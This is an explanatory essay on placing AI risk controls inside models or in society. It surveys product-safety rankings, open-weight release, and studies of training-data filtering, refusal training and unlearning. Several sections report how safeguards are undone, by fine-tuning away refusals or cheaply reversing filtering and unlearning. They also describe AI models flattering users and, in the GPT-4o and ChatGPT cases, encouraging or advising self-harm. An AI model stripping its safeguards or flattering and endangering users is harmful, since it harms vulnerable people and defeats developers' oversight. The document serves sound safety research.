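# Where to Place Controls on AI Risk: Inside AI Systems, in Society, or Both

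## What is a control on AI risk, and where can one be placed?

A control on AI risk is any measure that makes a harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Developers can build controls into an AI system, and governments, companies, hospitals and private citizens can place controls around it. People who work on AI policy still disagree about how to divide effort between the two.

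Many kinds of controls reduce the risk of a crash that injures someone. Carmakers fit brakes and airbags, engineers design junctions, instructors teach drivers, licensing offices keep untested drivers off the road, and police enforce speed limits. Controls are needed both inside and outside the car, because a well-built car can still kill a pedestrian and a careful driver still needs working brakes. The forum post *Controlling AGI Risk* uses road safety as a model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. It proposes treating every part of society, from tools and buildings to laws and customs, as a possible place for a control. One commenter replied that the post boils down to "Someone will have to do something", which is partly fair, since the post gives almost no examples of controls on AI. Listing such controls requires terms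 for what can go wrong and a map of the points where someone can intervene.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The ability of an AI model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) to write working attack code is a hazard. That ability can go unused for years, but harm occurs when someone runs the code and a hospital loses its patient records to them.

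A developer can measure a hazard in the laboratory, but harm also depends on who gets the model and what they do with it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover the setting in which people use it less systematically.

Some AI harms do not fit the ISO/IEC definition well. When somebody uses AI to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, it damages her mental health and her reputation. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards uses a wider definition that includes physical, mental, social and economic effects, so it also covers a company that loses only money.

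Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. According to ISO/IEC, the probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a dangerous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has a 10% chance each year of a computer break-in that would cost it $5 million. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year. Staff training that halves the chance of a break-in would reduce this to $250,000, as would backups that halve the cost of one. The remaining $250,000 is the residual risk, the risk left after a control is in place. ISO/IEC holds that every product keeps some residual risk, so the aim is a level that society will tolerate. Multiplication can give a frequent nuisance and a very unlikely catastrophe the same expected loss, though few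 people would treat them alike.

Writers on AI use several words for a control. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, prefer "mitigation", which they define as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. They collected 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025, and found that different people used even common terms for different activities. One such term was "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A commenter on *Controlling AGI Risk* uses "control" more narrowly, only for methods that keep an AI system in check even if it tries to behave harmfully, such as testing it in isolation and keeping the ability to shut it off. The product-safety sense covers those methods as well as speed limits and vaccine stockpiles.

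### From a model to a harm in five steps

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five steps. The first is development, when somebody builds a system with a given capability. The second is diffusion, when the system becomes available to users. The third is use, when somebody applies the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. The fourth is the initial harm, which is the first damaging result, and the fifth is the impact, which is the further losses that follow from it.

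Spear phishing illustrates the steps. In this kind of attack, someone sends a deceptive message tailored to one person to obtain a password or other secret. A developer trains a language model that writes fluent, personal prose and releases it to the public. A criminal uses the model to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee believes the message, and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files. He sells them to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

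A different type of measure acts before each step. The first two controls in the table apply general examples from Bernardi and colleagues to this attack. Bernardi and colleagues suggest the last three specifically for this attack.

| Step | Type of measure that acts before it | A control in the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Development | The developer trains the model to refuse requests for phishing messages |
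| Diffusion | Diffusion | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and closes the accounts of customers who break its terms |
| Use | Avoidance | The manufacturer makes the names and contact details of its staff hard to find |
| Initial harm | Defence | The manufacturer opens its most sensitive files to very few employees, each of whom needs a colleague's approval |
| Impact | Remedy | The manufacturer keeps false and misleading documents among the real ones |

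The later types of measure assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Avoidance assumes that the criminal has the model, and makes the attack harder or more costly to attempt. Defence assumes that he has sent the message, and remedy assumes that he has the files. Bernardi and colleagues call development and diffusion measures "capability-modifying" because they change which AI capabilities exist or who has them. They call avoidance, defence and remedy adaptation. They compare the division with climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others prepare society for the warming that happens anyway. They argue for more adaptation largely because a growing number of people can build or obtain advanced AI.

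Real measures are harder to classify than the table suggests. A prison sentence comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues class criminal penalties as avoidance because the threat of punishment influences people before they act. A measure's category also depends on which harm the analyst starts from. The rule that a colleague must approve each access to secret files is a defence if the initial harm is the criminal's access to those files. If the initial harm is the theft of an employee's password, the rule is a remedy because it takes effect after the theft. Bernardi and colleagues accept that one case can fit the chain in several equally valid ways, and advise choosing a particular use, harm or impact first and working out the other steps from there.

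Analysts have even more choice about where to mark the initial harm in an accident, because there is no attacker whose first success would mark it. In one of the paper's examples, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. The paper places the initial harm at the point where AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, with no human in a position to oversee them.

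### Four places for a control

The chain shows when a control acts. Ziosi and colleagues sort measures by where they sit, using four levels: data, model, system, and the surrounding "ecosystem". They take this order from a ranking of reliability in safety engineering. The first three levels correspond to the training data, the model, and the software around the model. A control that an AI system's maker or operator builds into any of these is an inside control. A control at the fourth level, the wider society, is a societal control.

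A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data (the text, images and other material it learns from) before training begins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that remove images of child sexual abuse, and others that leave a model knowing less about dangerous biology. Filtering is poorly suited to preventing phishing, because a model that can write a courteous business email has already learned most of what it needs to write a phishing message.

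Developers add controls to the model itself through further training. They reward the model for refusing harmful requests, or try "machine unlearning", which aims to remove a capability the model has already learned. Data and model controls both belong to the development step.

Controls in the software around the model include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and limits on what the system can reach, such as the internet. They do not change the model itself. A separate program that blocks the phishing message before the criminal sees it is a control in the software, whereas the model's refusal to write the message is a control in the model. Most software controls belong to diffusion, since they set the terms on which people get the capability.

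Avoidance, defence and remedy fall mostly to wider society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives examples for many risks. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Organisations can find and patch weaknesses in their software before attackers use them. The law can hold people liable for making or spreading unauthorised synthetic images.

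Bengio and colleagues group such measures under resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. DNA screening helps a society resist a biological attack, contact tracing and quarantine help it absorb the shock, stored vaccines and antibiotics help it recover, and stronger international biosecurity rules help it adapt. Adaptation is one of these four functions, but Bernardi and colleagues use the word for nearly everything that society does. Ziosi and colleagues use "ecosystem" to mean something narrower than society as a whole, mainly what AI developers can do to help others protect themselves, such as documenting their models and reporting serious incidents. It would not include stored vaccines.

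### Controls that are partly inside and partly outside

Controls range from those inside an AI system to those outside it, and identity checks on customers fall somewhere in the middle. Banks call these checks "know your customer". An AI company can ask for proof of identity before it lets someone use a model with advanced knowledge of viruses.

Specialists classify user verification differently. Casper and colleagues treat it as something a developer can do because the developer controls the channel through which customers reach the model. Saeri and colleagues place systems that verify users under "access management", which they count as an operational process rather than a technical safeguard. Bengio and colleagues list know-your-customer protocols among society's means of resisting biological and chemical attacks.

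A customer identity check can be classed as a control inside the AI system or in society. It could count as inside because it runs in the AI company's own sign-up software. But it examines a person and changes nothing in the model, and its reliability depends on passports and company registers, which governments maintain. When a DNA manufacturer runs the same check on a buyer, the control is clearly societal.

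Watermarks are another mixed case, because a developer can have its system embed a hidden pattern in every image it produces, but the pattern protects nobody until a social media platform or a newspaper looks for it. Staged release, in which a developer opens a model to gradually larger groups, is entirely the developer's decision, but Bernardi and colleagues value it partly because it gives everyone else time to prepare. For controls like these, saying who operates them and what they depend on is more informative than classifying them as either inside AI systems or in society.

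### Open-weight models

The available controls depend heavily on how a developer releases its model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it answers a request. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers can use it through an application or send it requests from their own programs, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. "Open source" usually means more than this, including the training code and a permissive licence. Open weights let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, let researchers study the model directly, and let developers adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

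A developer that hosts its own model keeps several controls over it after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, limiting how fast requests come in, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and withdrawing the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy.

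In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two models.

Inside controls are also weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. Refusals are part of the model and harder to remove, but a user can still remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the user chooses. In the phishing case, a developer that publishes its weights gives up the diffusion control altogether, and a determined criminal can undo the development control.

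Most of the developer's remaining opportunities come before release, when it can choose the training data, test how the model behaves after tampering, and limit access for a trial period. Developers can also embed "fingerprints" that help trace altered copies back to the original after release, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that such signals are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. It also suggests watching for abuse of comparable hosted systems for clues to what people may be doing with downloaded copies, which developers can't see. Other parties keep some control too. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take down a harmful version, and a company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can filter their requests much as the original developer would have.

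Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. Meta first offered its Llama model to researchers on request, but someone leaked it online within a week, according to Bernardi and colleagues.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. In biology the gap has at times been very small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A hazard that first appears in a hosted model, where the developer has all its controls in place, is therefore likely to appear in a downloadable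 model within about a year.

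## Why would a control nearer the source work better?

An AI developer has more ways to keep a dangerous capability from criminals before releasing a model than after. Engineers have long claimed more generally that a control works better the closer it acts to the source of a danger. They developed this idea for factories, chemical plants and consumer products, and the reasons behind it only partly apply to AI.

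### The workplace ranking

The best-known version is the hierarchy of controls, which ranks five ways of protecting workers. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, puts elimination first, which means removing the hazard. Next is substitution, which replaces the hazard with something safer. Engineering controls then separate workers from the hazard. Administrative controls change how people work, and personal protective equipment comes last. The right-hand column of the table applies the same order to biological weapons.

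| Level | Workplace example | Rough equivalent for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | A factory stops using a toxic chemical | A developer leaves dangerous biology out of the training data |
| Substitution | A printer switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks | A university gives students a model without advanced virology instead of one with it |
| Engineering controls | Ventilation carries fumes away | A filter blocks dangerous answers |
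| Administrative controls | Managers train staff and limit who may enter an area | A laboratory trains its staff and limits who may use the model |
| Protective equipment | Workers wear respirators | The public wears respirators during an outbreak |

NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". A respirator protects only the worker who wears it properly every time, while removing a toxic chemical from the factory protects everyone there from it. Employers still need the lower levels when nothing else makes the work safe, or while they are putting better controls in place.

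NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution are often hard to introduce into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage. It also warns that a substitute can bring new risks.

### Inherent safety in chemical plants

In 1974 an explosion destroyed much of a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. Until then, engineers had mostly made plants safer by adding things such as better procedures, more automatic cut-offs and better emergency response, according to NSPE, the American society for professional engineers.

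In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI argued that companies should remove hazards where feasible before relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2012). Engineers now call this inherently safer design, and it has four strategies. A designer can keep less of a dangerous substance on site, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that operators have fewer chances to make a mistake.

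People practiced inherently safer design long before it had that name. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of Alfred Nobel, who invented dynamite in 1867 by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert material, which made it safer to handle.

The principal cause of the Flixborough disaster was a badly engineered bypass pipe. Murphy and Ackroyd point out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable material, or if the cyclohexane inside it had been below its normal boiling point. Liquid above that temperature vaporises quickly when it escapes, and the vapour can form an explosive cloud. Neither change would have required anyone to foresee that the bypass would fail.

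### The three steps of Guide 51

ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives product designers a shorter ranking, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For example, the designer of a paper shredder can make the slot too narrow for a child's fingers, fit a switch that stops the blades when someone opens the lid, and print a warning on the front.

ISO/IEC puts safe design first because safety that is part of the product is likely to last, while guards "can fail or be violated" and users may ignore instructions. Designers must therefore add guards when design alone cannot reasonably remove or sufficiently reduce a risk, and they may not substitute a warning for either safe design or guards. Training, supervision and protective equipment come later, once the product is in use.

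Ziosi and colleagues favour Guide 51 over more general risk standards for advanced AI because it focuses on preventing harm to people. For an image generator, inherently safe design could mean training the model without nude pictures, so that it never learns to produce a convincing naked body. A guard would be a filter that checks each finished picture, and information for users would include terms that forbid sexual images of real people.

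A model's trained refusals are harder to classify. They are part of the product, as inherently safe design is, but the model may still have the dangerous ability. In that respect, a refusal is more like the switch on the shredder's lid than the narrow slot.

### Do higher-ranked controls prevent more injuries?

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared injuries before and after a measure with those in a control group, and 54 followed injuries over time.

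Many of the results are odds ratios. The odds of injury are the number of workers who get hurt divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio divides the odds with a safety measure by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower one means fewer injuries. Over follow-up periods of up to a year, the ratio was 0.28 for engineering controls, 0.86 for enforcement of safety laws and 0.90 for teaching. The result for teaching was compatible with no effect.

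Suppose 10 in every 100 workers would otherwise get hurt. Engineering controls would reduce that to about 3, and either enforcement or teaching would reduce it to about 9.

The figure for engineering controls comes from very few studies, none of them randomised, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.75. A randomised trial of safer hospital needles found a ratio of 0.72, but it was too small to rule out the possibility that the needles had no effect.

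Comparisons within one trade are more informative. West Virginia logging companies that replaced some of their chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines had an odds ratio of 0.27 compared with companies that did not. A separate programme that offered loggers in the same state eight hours of training and visits to work sites had a ratio of 1.00. Companies that can afford the machines may be safer for other reasons too, but those reasons would have to account for a very large difference.

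How well safer needles worked depended on what else the hospital did. In two studies, hospitals trained their staff and then took the old needles away, and needle injuries fell by 51% and 80%. A Texas hospital introduced safer equipment but left the older devices available, and injuries fell by 22%.

The strongest counterexample involves protective equipment, the lowest level of the ranking. A metalworking employer in Norway made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell by about 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and were still low ten years later. The study only tracked rates at one employer over time, so something else may have contributed. Still, the goggles and the needles suggest that a control's rank may matter less than whether people can avoid using it. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls work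 best when they do not depend on workers choosing to use them, but their evidence on this is mixed. In the studies that followed injuries over time, controls that needed action from workers had about the same average effect as those that did not.

A weaker control can also prevent more injuries in total if it reaches more people, which is why Dyreborg and colleagues think enforcement is worthwhile despite its small effect. At the same rate of 10 injuries per 100 workers, enforcement covering a million workers would prevent about 13,000 injuries, while engineering controls covering 50,000 would prevent about 3,500.

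The review does not test the whole ranking. It found too few studies of administrative controls to rate them, and its search ended in July 2015. It also deals mainly with accidents. A worker who removes a guard is usually in a hurry, but a criminal may spend weeks trying to get past an AI system's safeguards.

### When the argument holds for AI

The engineering case for early controls has three premises: they do not rely on people behaving well later, they cover every later path to harm, and they do not require anyone to detect the danger when it arises.

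A model that never learned how to make a virus more dangerous cannot explain it to anyone, whether careless or malicious. But a control that users can undo still relies on people behaving well. NIOSH says that the most effective engineering controls prevent users from tampering with them. Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so those refusals don't meet this standard.

Early controls also rely on the people who build them to behave well, though these may be a few hundred staff rather than millions of users. Someone at the developer has to filter the training data carefully, perhaps while the company is hurrying to release the model before a competitor. If ten companies train similar models, all ten have to do this.

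An early control on a chemical tank covers every later path, since an empty tank cannot leak through any of its pipes, but an early control on an AI model covers only the harms that pass through that model. Criminals may have other models, textbooks, or an expert willing to help, and people were making fake sexual images with photo-editing software before AI could do it.

Suppose that criminals attempt 100 attacks that would all otherwise succeed. In 80 of them they use a model whose built-in control stops 90%, and in the other 20 they use a different tool. The control stops 72 attacks, and 28 succeed. With a control at the victims' end that stops 75% of attacks, whatever tool the criminals use, only 25 would succeed. If the criminals retried half of the 72 blocked attacks with the other tool and succeeded, the number of successful attacks under the built-in control would rise from 28 to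 64.

Wide coverage also has a drawback. A developer that removes a model's ability to find software flaws takes it from attackers, but also from programmers who would have used it to find and fix those flaws. Guide 51 warns designers about measures against one risk that create another, intolerable one. A software patch avoids this problem because it closes the flaw to attackers and leaves the model as useful as before.

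Removing a hazard at its source also removes the need to detect it. An empty tank, for example, needs no leak detector. But many controls inside AI systems still depend on detection. A filter on a model's answers has to pick out a few dangerous ones among millions of harmless ones before the user sees them, and refusals work only if the model responds differently to harmful requests.

Removing dangerous material from the training data involves detection too, but the developer can do it months in advance and check the results. It is hard to know what to remove, though, because the developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. A chemical company, by contrast, knows that cyclohexane burns before filling a tank with it. Some abilities, such as writing phishing messages, are also too close to ordinary skills to remove separately.

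All three premises hold for a control that removes a dangerous ability users cannot restore or get elsewhere. For other controls, the argument is a good reason for developers to look for early controls first, but it doesn't guarantee that the earliest one will be the most effective.

### The ranking in European law

The EU's AI Act applies a similar ranking to "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in a product. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must then add "mitigation and control measures addressing risks that cannot be eliminated". Finally, it must inform, and sometimes train, the organisations that use the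 system.

These are nearly the same steps as in Guide 51, in the same order. Guide 51 calls its list an "order of priority", but Article 9 only implies the priority by reserving mitigation measures for risks that the provider could not eliminate. The AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so it includes a hiring program that discriminates against women, which ISO/IEC's definition of harm would probably leave out.

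Article 9 ranks only the measures a provider can take on its own product. It applies to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it does not compare the value of better refusals with that of a vaccine stockpile. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own duties under a separate chapter of the AI Act.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers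 the part of the AI Act that contains Article 9.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management.

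### Accidents without a single root cause

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, to AI. Leveson objects to treating an accident as a chain of events that begins with a root cause. In her view, safety depends on how machines, people and institutions interact. Investigators who look for a root cause tend to stop at a broken part or an operator's mistake and overlook the conditions that made the accident likely.

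Dobbe cites a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla first said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. US investigators acknowledged mistakes by both drivers, but they also found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path and that it let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. All of these factors contributed to the death, so calling any one of them the source is the analyst's choice.

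Hurricane Katrina illustrates the objection on a larger scale. When the hurricane struck in 2005, levees around New Orleans failed and much of the city flooded. The hurricane, the broken levees, weakened public services and decaying infrastructure together contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The levees are an obvious candidate for the root cause, and the authorities later built a $14.5 billion flood control system. Stronger levees would keep out more water, but they would not help residents who had no way to leave if the levees failed again.

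Defenders of the ranking can reply that it does not require a single root cause, only that some points where people can act come before others. In New Orleans, the choice of where to build came first, then the levees, the evacuation, and the rescue boats. AIChE describes building a village on high ground, instead of managing floods with dikes and walls, as an early form of inherently safer design. By that standard, the levee was a guard, which belongs to Guide 51's middle step, and not the source of the danger.

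Flixborough also supports the reply, because a smaller stock of flammable liquid would have limited the damage from almost any leak, whatever caused it. Dobbe also wants designers to remove hazards from the system as a whole, so he objects more to narrow explanations of accidents than to early action.

The reply works when two controls lie on the same path to a harm, but less well for conditions that affect many points at once. For example, a shortage of public money can weaken a city's levees, evacuation plans and hospitals, so it has no single place in the order.

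The reply fails when events form a loop. Dobbe describes software that predicts where crime will happen. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become training data, and the software then sends more police to the same places. A developer could correct the model, or a police force could change its patrols, but neither the model nor the patrols come first in the loop.

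It may also be too late to act at an early point. By 2005, building New Orleans on higher ground was no longer realistic, just as a developer cannot filter the training data of a model that people have already downloaded.

Even where there is a clear order, the earliest point of control may lie outside the AI system. When a teenager uses an app to make a sexual image of a classmate, the app's developer could have acted first by blocking such images. But a law against such apps, which is a societal control, might have stopped the developer even earlier, before the app was built.

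## How well do controls inside AI systems work?

If the engineers' ranking holds for AI, filtering the training data should work better than training the finished model to refuse harmful requests, and refusal training should work better than filters in the software around the model. Researchers have tested each of these controls by trying to break it.

### Filtering the training data

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. To keep a subject out of what the model learns, a developer has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions, remove them, and train the model from scratch on the rest.

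O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used an AI model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program then searched every document in the training data for those terms. More than 91% passed and went straight into the training set. A document with two or more of the terms could go on to a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which estimated whether the document was really about dangerous biology or only shared some of its vocabulary.

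In the strict version of the filter, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of pretraining. In a milder version, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the smaller collection. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

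The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the unfiltered text and the others from filtered versions. The team compared them using a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. A model could score 46% on this set by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

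Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. That was more than ten times what the best controls added after pretraining could withstand. The team also tested harmless retraining, since companies often adapt a model to their own documents. Retraining on Wikipedia articles did not bring the filtered knowledge back, but it quickly undid the controls that the team had added after pretraining.

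Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gave it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models answered them well. They point out that a person who already has the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A control added after pretraining made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the combinations the team tested withstood every attack. The team also added false biology to the training data, but this failed and in some cases raised the filtered models' scores.

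These models were fairly weak, even for their size, and the questions tested facts related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them. The strict filter also removed a lot of harmless science, and standard tests might not reveal everything a model loses as a result.

### The price of putting knowledge back

Retraining a model for ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it.

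O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be the harder part. The dataset and test questions used in their experiments cost over $200,000 to make, and that material is a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. A criminal might need tens of thousands of dollars and an expert's help to assemble something comparable. If so, filtering protects more against people who lack data and expertise than against people who lack computers.

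Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. This filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

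The team then trained the models on the removed sequences. Restoring the largest model's lost abilities cost at most $79 of computing, and most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Developers already rely on this kind of filtering for two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for such models. The cost of reversing the filtering rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Their tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the danger that skill creates, which nobody yet knows how to calculate for these models.

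Better filtering can make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed single tokens rather than whole documents, so an article about farming would lose its two sentences on food poisoning and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models got larger.

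Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing the unlearning. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much, far below the advantage of more than ten times in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different tests. *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical articles. Filtering's advantage over unlearning in durability therefore depends on the filter and the test.

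A developer can add a second control to filtering during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the model to predict some of the removed documents less well. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as many tokens, up from about 3 times as many in the smallest model. General ability hardly changed, though the model lost slightly more biology than with filtering alone.

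Even a twentyfold increase in the text an attacker needs can leave the total small. The billion-parameter model had learned from roughly 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could restore its medical predictions with about one ten-thousandth as much text. Nobody has published the same experiment on a model as capable as the leading commercial ones, where both the knowledge and the effort needed to restore it might be very different.

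### Refusal training and unlearning

Most developers leave a lot of risky knowledge in the model and train it not to share it. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they rate highly. If raters rate a polite refusal above instructions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them.

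A model's safeguards make it safer in everyday use but do not stop a persistent attacker. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) collected results that developers had reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attacks using inputs designed to get around the safeguards succeeded less often over that period, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

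If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a control that stops 93% of single attempts will still fail about half the time against an attacker who makes ten. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first.

Human ratings are also flawed, as Ziosi and colleagues note, because people make mistakes, disagree with one another and tend to reward flattery, which teaches models to tell users what they want to hear. Developers also test refusals mostly in short conversations, although some harm builds up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT had given him harmful advice. Testing one answer at a time could miss such a pattern.

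Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training. One common method retrains the model until its internal activity on dangerous text looks like random noise, while keeping its activity on ordinary text the same. Another redirects the activity that dangerous text triggers. O'Brien and colleagues found that, before anyone tampered with the models, the second method worked about as well as filtering. But Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed unlearning by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples.

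One explanation is that these methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites work that describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A model learns chemistry over billions of words of pretraining. A short period of extra training can teach it not to use that knowledge, but leaves most of it in place. An attacker then only has to undo the extra training, whereas they would have to teach the chemistry to a model that had never learned it.

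The retraining experiments fit this explanation. When Rathi and Radford retrained a model after unlearning, its predictions about medical text improved sharply almost at once, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. Glarou and Jaggi added unlearning to a model that had already been filtered. At a billion parameters, this raised the amount of text needed to restore the knowledge by only about 1.5 times, compared with 20 times for suppression during pretraining, even though both methods used the same amount of medical text. So suppression can last, at least in small models, if the developer applies it during pretraining.

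### Why filtering works for virology but not for insults

Ziosi and colleagues report that, across several studies, filtering can robustly keep models from learning complex subjects such as science and engineering but has not removed simpler tendencies such as toxicity (insulting or hateful language). In some experiments, models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were easier to provoke into using such language after safety training than models trained on more.

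O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered versions. The researchers suggest that the effect of filtering depends on how much precise information a behaviour needs. A model can learn the steps of a laboratory procedure only from the small share of documents that describe them, but it can be rude without specialised knowledge.

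Rathi and Radford's related explanation is that a model without medical training can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, so a developer can easily train it to refuse such questions. Their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it refused ordinary questions no more often. A toxic sentence, by contrast, consists mostly of words that also appear in the harmless sentences the model was trained on, so the model may need to be trained on insults to recognise them.

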